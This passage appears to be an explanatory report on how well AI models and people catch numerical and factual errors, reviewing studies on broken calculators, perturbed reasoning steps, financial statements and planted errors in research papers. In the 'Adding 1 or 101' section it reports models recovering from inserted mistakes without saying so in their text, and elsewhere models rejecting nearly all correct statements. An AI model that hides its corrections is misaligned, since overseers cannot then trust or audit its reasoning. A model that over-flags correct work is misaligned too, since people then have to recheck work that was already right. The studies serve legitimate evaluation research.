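It is optimistic to assume that the manager and the AI miss errors independently, because some errors are hard for everyone. Suppose half of the near misses pass every quick check, and the manager misses 90% of these and the AI 80%. On the other half, she misses 30% and the AI 20%. Overall, she still misses 60% and the AI 50%. But even if their misses are independent within each half, 72% of the hard errors and 6% of the easy ones get past both of them. That is 39% of all near misses, compared with 30% if their misses were independent overall.

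An AI checker helps less with far-off errors. If the manager misses only 20% of those, a perfect checker would catch 20 in 100 that she would have missed, compared with 60 in 100 for near misses.

Adding an AI checker also increases false alarms. If she and the AI each wrongly doubt 10% of correct totals, independently of each other, at least one of them will doubt 19% of the correct totals.

### A broken calculator

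Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) tested in *Tools Fail* whether language models detect a calculator's mistakes. They wrote 300 problems such as 9 × (20 + 7) and gave each a wrong calculator output by replacing one digit, flipping the sign, or adding or removing digits. In one task, the model had to solve the problem with the calculator's help. In another, where half of the outputs were correct, it only had to accept or reject the output.

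| Model | Solved alone (best prompt) | Solved with broken calculator | Correct accept-or-reject decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 85% | 23% | 79% |
| GPT-4 | 90% | 76% | 92% |
| Command-R | 63% | 16% | 62% |
| Command-R+ | 77% | 57% | 83% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 90% | 84% | 92% |

The last two columns are for prompts that gave no warning about errors. GPT-3.5 could solve most of the problems alone but usually failed when it had a wrong output to copy. A one-line warning raised its accept-or-reject accuracy from 79% to 86%.

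The models rejected outputs more often when the edit distance was larger, but the numerical difference had no clear effect. The two scales can rank errors differently, as they did for the two lunch totals.

Numerical distance may still affect the models' performance. Large absolute differences occur mostly in problems with large answers, and the models did worse on those, which could hide an effect of distance. Relative difference would have been a fairer test. Edit distance is also confounded. Replacing a digit or flipping a sign is always one edit, so any output two or more edits away must have gained or lost digits.

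Models also differed in which changes they caught best. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 were best at catching flipped signs, GPT-3.5 and Command-R at catching added or missing digits, and Command-R+ at catching a wrong last digit. So even if two models missed the same number of errors, each might catch errors that the other missed.

### Adding 1 or 101

In *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, Yee, Li and colleagues (2024) varied distance more directly. They took maths word problems that a model had solved correctly, raised one number in its written working by 1 or by 101, and had the model continue from there. The model counted as having "recovered" if it still reached the right answer. The table pools four sets of problems, with roughly 1,000 altered solutions per model at each distance.

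| Model | Recovered after +1 | Recovered after +101 | Visible correction after +1 | Visible correction after +101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 76% | 97% | 56% | 87% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 64% | 89% | 3% | 2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 49% | 89% | 4% | 16% |

All three models recovered more often from the larger error. Adding 1 and adding 101 produce the same last digit, so both errors fail the same last-digit and odd-or-even checks. The difference in recovery must come from the number's size or its extra digits. Adding 101 to a small number usually increases the edit distance too, so this result is compatible with the calculator experiment.

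However, a model can recover from an error without reporting it. Claude 3 Opus usually reached the right answer with nothing in its text to explain how. That wouldn't help the manager, who needs to know which figure is wrong. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) finds that newer models, which reason at length before answering, also recover silently from inserted mistakes.

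GPT-4's recovery from errors also depended on the surrounding text. In a separate test that changed numbers by 1 to 3, it recovered from between 95% and 99% of errors that miscopied an earlier number, but only between 26% and 54% when the same wrong result appeared twice in the working. An error that fits the rest of the text may be hard for models to catch, as the word "survivors" was for people reading about a plane crash.

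Newer models have replaced all seven models in these two experiments, so the percentages are now mainly of historical interest.

### Small and large errors in company accounts

*FinVerBench* (Panda, 2026), a newer test, varied the size of errors over a wider range. It changed one figure at a time, by 0.5% to 20% or more, in the financial statements of 43 large American companies. The main comparison used 43 correct statements and 62 wrong ones.

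Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic, caught all 62 errors and raised no false alarms. It seemed to have no trouble with errors below 1%, but many altered figures had stray decimals. For example, raising $532 million by 0.5% gives $534.66 million, which stands out in a statement that otherwise uses whole millions. When Panda rounded the altered figures, the model caught 49 of the 62 errors (79%). The breakdown by size covers only the unrounded statements, so it doesn't show whether the 13 missed errors were mostly small.

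Panda also tested an ordinary program that checks 15 accounting rules, such as whether assets equal liabilities plus equity. It caught about half of the errors with no false alarms. Its detection rate was about the same for small and large errors, because it caught any change to a figure its rules covered and missed even huge changes to other figures. This was with almost no tolerance for discrepancies, and a larger tolerance would let small errors through. Such a program could complement a human checker well, because its misses don't depend on how far an error is from the correct answer. For the lunch bill, a spreadsheet that multiplies 38 by £12.50 would catch £485 as surely as £4,750.

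Nine of the 14 language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 (both from 2026), rejected at least 95% of the correct statements, so their perfect or nearly perfect detection rates mean very little. At a 95% false-alarm rate, the manager in the earlier cost example would have to recheck 836 of the 880 correct totals.

The test probably caused some of these false alarms. The statements left out some items, while the instructions listed simple sums to check. GPT-4.1 added up Cisco's cash, unpaid customer bills and inventory, got $18.2 billion, and flagged the statement because it gave current assets as $35.0 billion. The arithmetic was right, but the $35.0 billion included assets that the statement didn't list. With different instructions, the models might reject fewer correct statements.

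### Mathematical solutions and research papers

Other recent work sorts errors by kind instead of distance. Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, asked models to find the first wrong step in a student's solution. GPT-4o found it in 54% of solutions to primary-school problems and 39% of solutions to harder ones. Giving GPT-4o a correct solution raised these figures only to 64% and 44%. A model's ability to solve a problem was only weakly related to its ability to find the student's mistake. Newer models have since replaced GPT-4o and the five others in the study.

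Subtle errors seem harder for AI checkers to catch. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Floating-Point Error Classification* (2026) tested whether models recognise numerical faults in code, using a score that falls with both misses and false alarms. The models averaged 0.83 for division by zero but 0.62 for cancellation, in which subtracting two nearly equal numbers destroys precision.

In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) inserted 145 errors into 55 machine-learning manuscripts and had two older models review them. The models caught 12.1% of the errors under ordinary instructions and 22.2% when told to cross-check claims. Under the ordinary instructions, neither model caught any reversed trend, such as "accuracy degrades with depth" where the tables showed an improvement. A reversed trend is far from the correct answer in meaning, but a reviewer can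 find it only by comparing the sentence with the tables.

Newer models did much better on a different set of papers. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and tested general-purpose models and two commercial review tools. GPT-5.5 caught the most, 71, and the weakest tool caught 30. Litvak reports that *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) used a similar method on 74 papers from eight fields, and that its best system caught 71.6%. OpenAI has since released a newer model than GPT-5.5, so current systems may catch more.

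Litvak did not measure false alarms. GPT-5.5 caught 71 errors but made 512 comments. Some of the other comments may have identified real faults in the original papers, but an author would still have had to read all 512.

### Do the misses overlap?

Litvak's results show how much a second AI can add to a first. Together, all the systems caught 93 errors, 22 more than the best one alone. But the systems tended to miss the same errors. All 11 systems in the main comparison missed 7 errors in 100, when they would have missed fewer than one in 1,000 if their misses had been independent.

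*Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports similar overlap among AI judges, with nine leading models providing only about as much independent information as two. Asking more models therefore adds less information than it would if the models were independent.

Whether models and people miss the same errors matters more to the manager, but the evidence on this is indirect. All seven errors that every system missed were omissions. In one paper, for example, Litvak had removed the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures. People also find omissions harder to spot than contradictions, so an AI checker may be least able to catch the errors that people most need help finding.

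The way developers train AI systems could also increase the overlap. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that the errors left in AI-generated research will resemble the ones people miss, partly because people supervise the training. If people supervised the checker's training in the same way, it might learn to accept those errors too. This is an argument rather than a measurement, and it applies less to arithmetic, where a program can supply the right answer during training.

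### People who check with an AI's help

An AI critique is a written explanation of what might be wrong with an answer. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) describes an earlier study in which people found about 50% more flaws in summaries when they could also read AI critiques.

None of these studies compares how much critiques help people catch near misses and far-off errors, but the gain can't be 50% for both in the manager's case. A 50% gain would raise her detection rate for near misses from 40% to 60%. She already catches 80% of far-off errors, so that rate can rise by at most 25%, to 100%. Critiques therefore have more room to help with near misses, but only if the AI notices them.

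A critique can also be wrong. The closest evidence on the harm this does comes from *EduPanel* (2026), in which experts rated teaching videos and could revise their ratings after seeing an AI's assessment. The researchers had planted errors in some assessments. Experts caught 44% of these errors and wrongly doubted 10% of the correct assessments, which gives a d′ of about 1.1.

The planted errors did little damage to the experts' own ratings. Experts revised 21% of their 312 ratings after seeing a planted error, and 17% of those revisions, or about 11 ratings, were misdirected by the study's criteria. But experts also revised only 17% of their ratings after seeing a correct assessment. They were hard to mislead partly because they seldom changed their ratings, which also limits how much a correct assessment can help.

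The manager might ignore good advice in the same way. In the independent case, the AI catches 30 of the 60 near misses that she overlooks. If she dismisses half of those warnings, 45 near misses get through instead of 30.

She might also check less carefully when the AI finds nothing wrong, as some people apparently did when an AI drew no box around a target. Suppose she would normally overlook 60% of the 50 near misses that the AI passes, but overlooks 80% because she trusts its verdict. Then 40 go uncaught instead of 30, even if she acts on every correct warning. She could avoid this by checking each total before she sees the AI's verdict.
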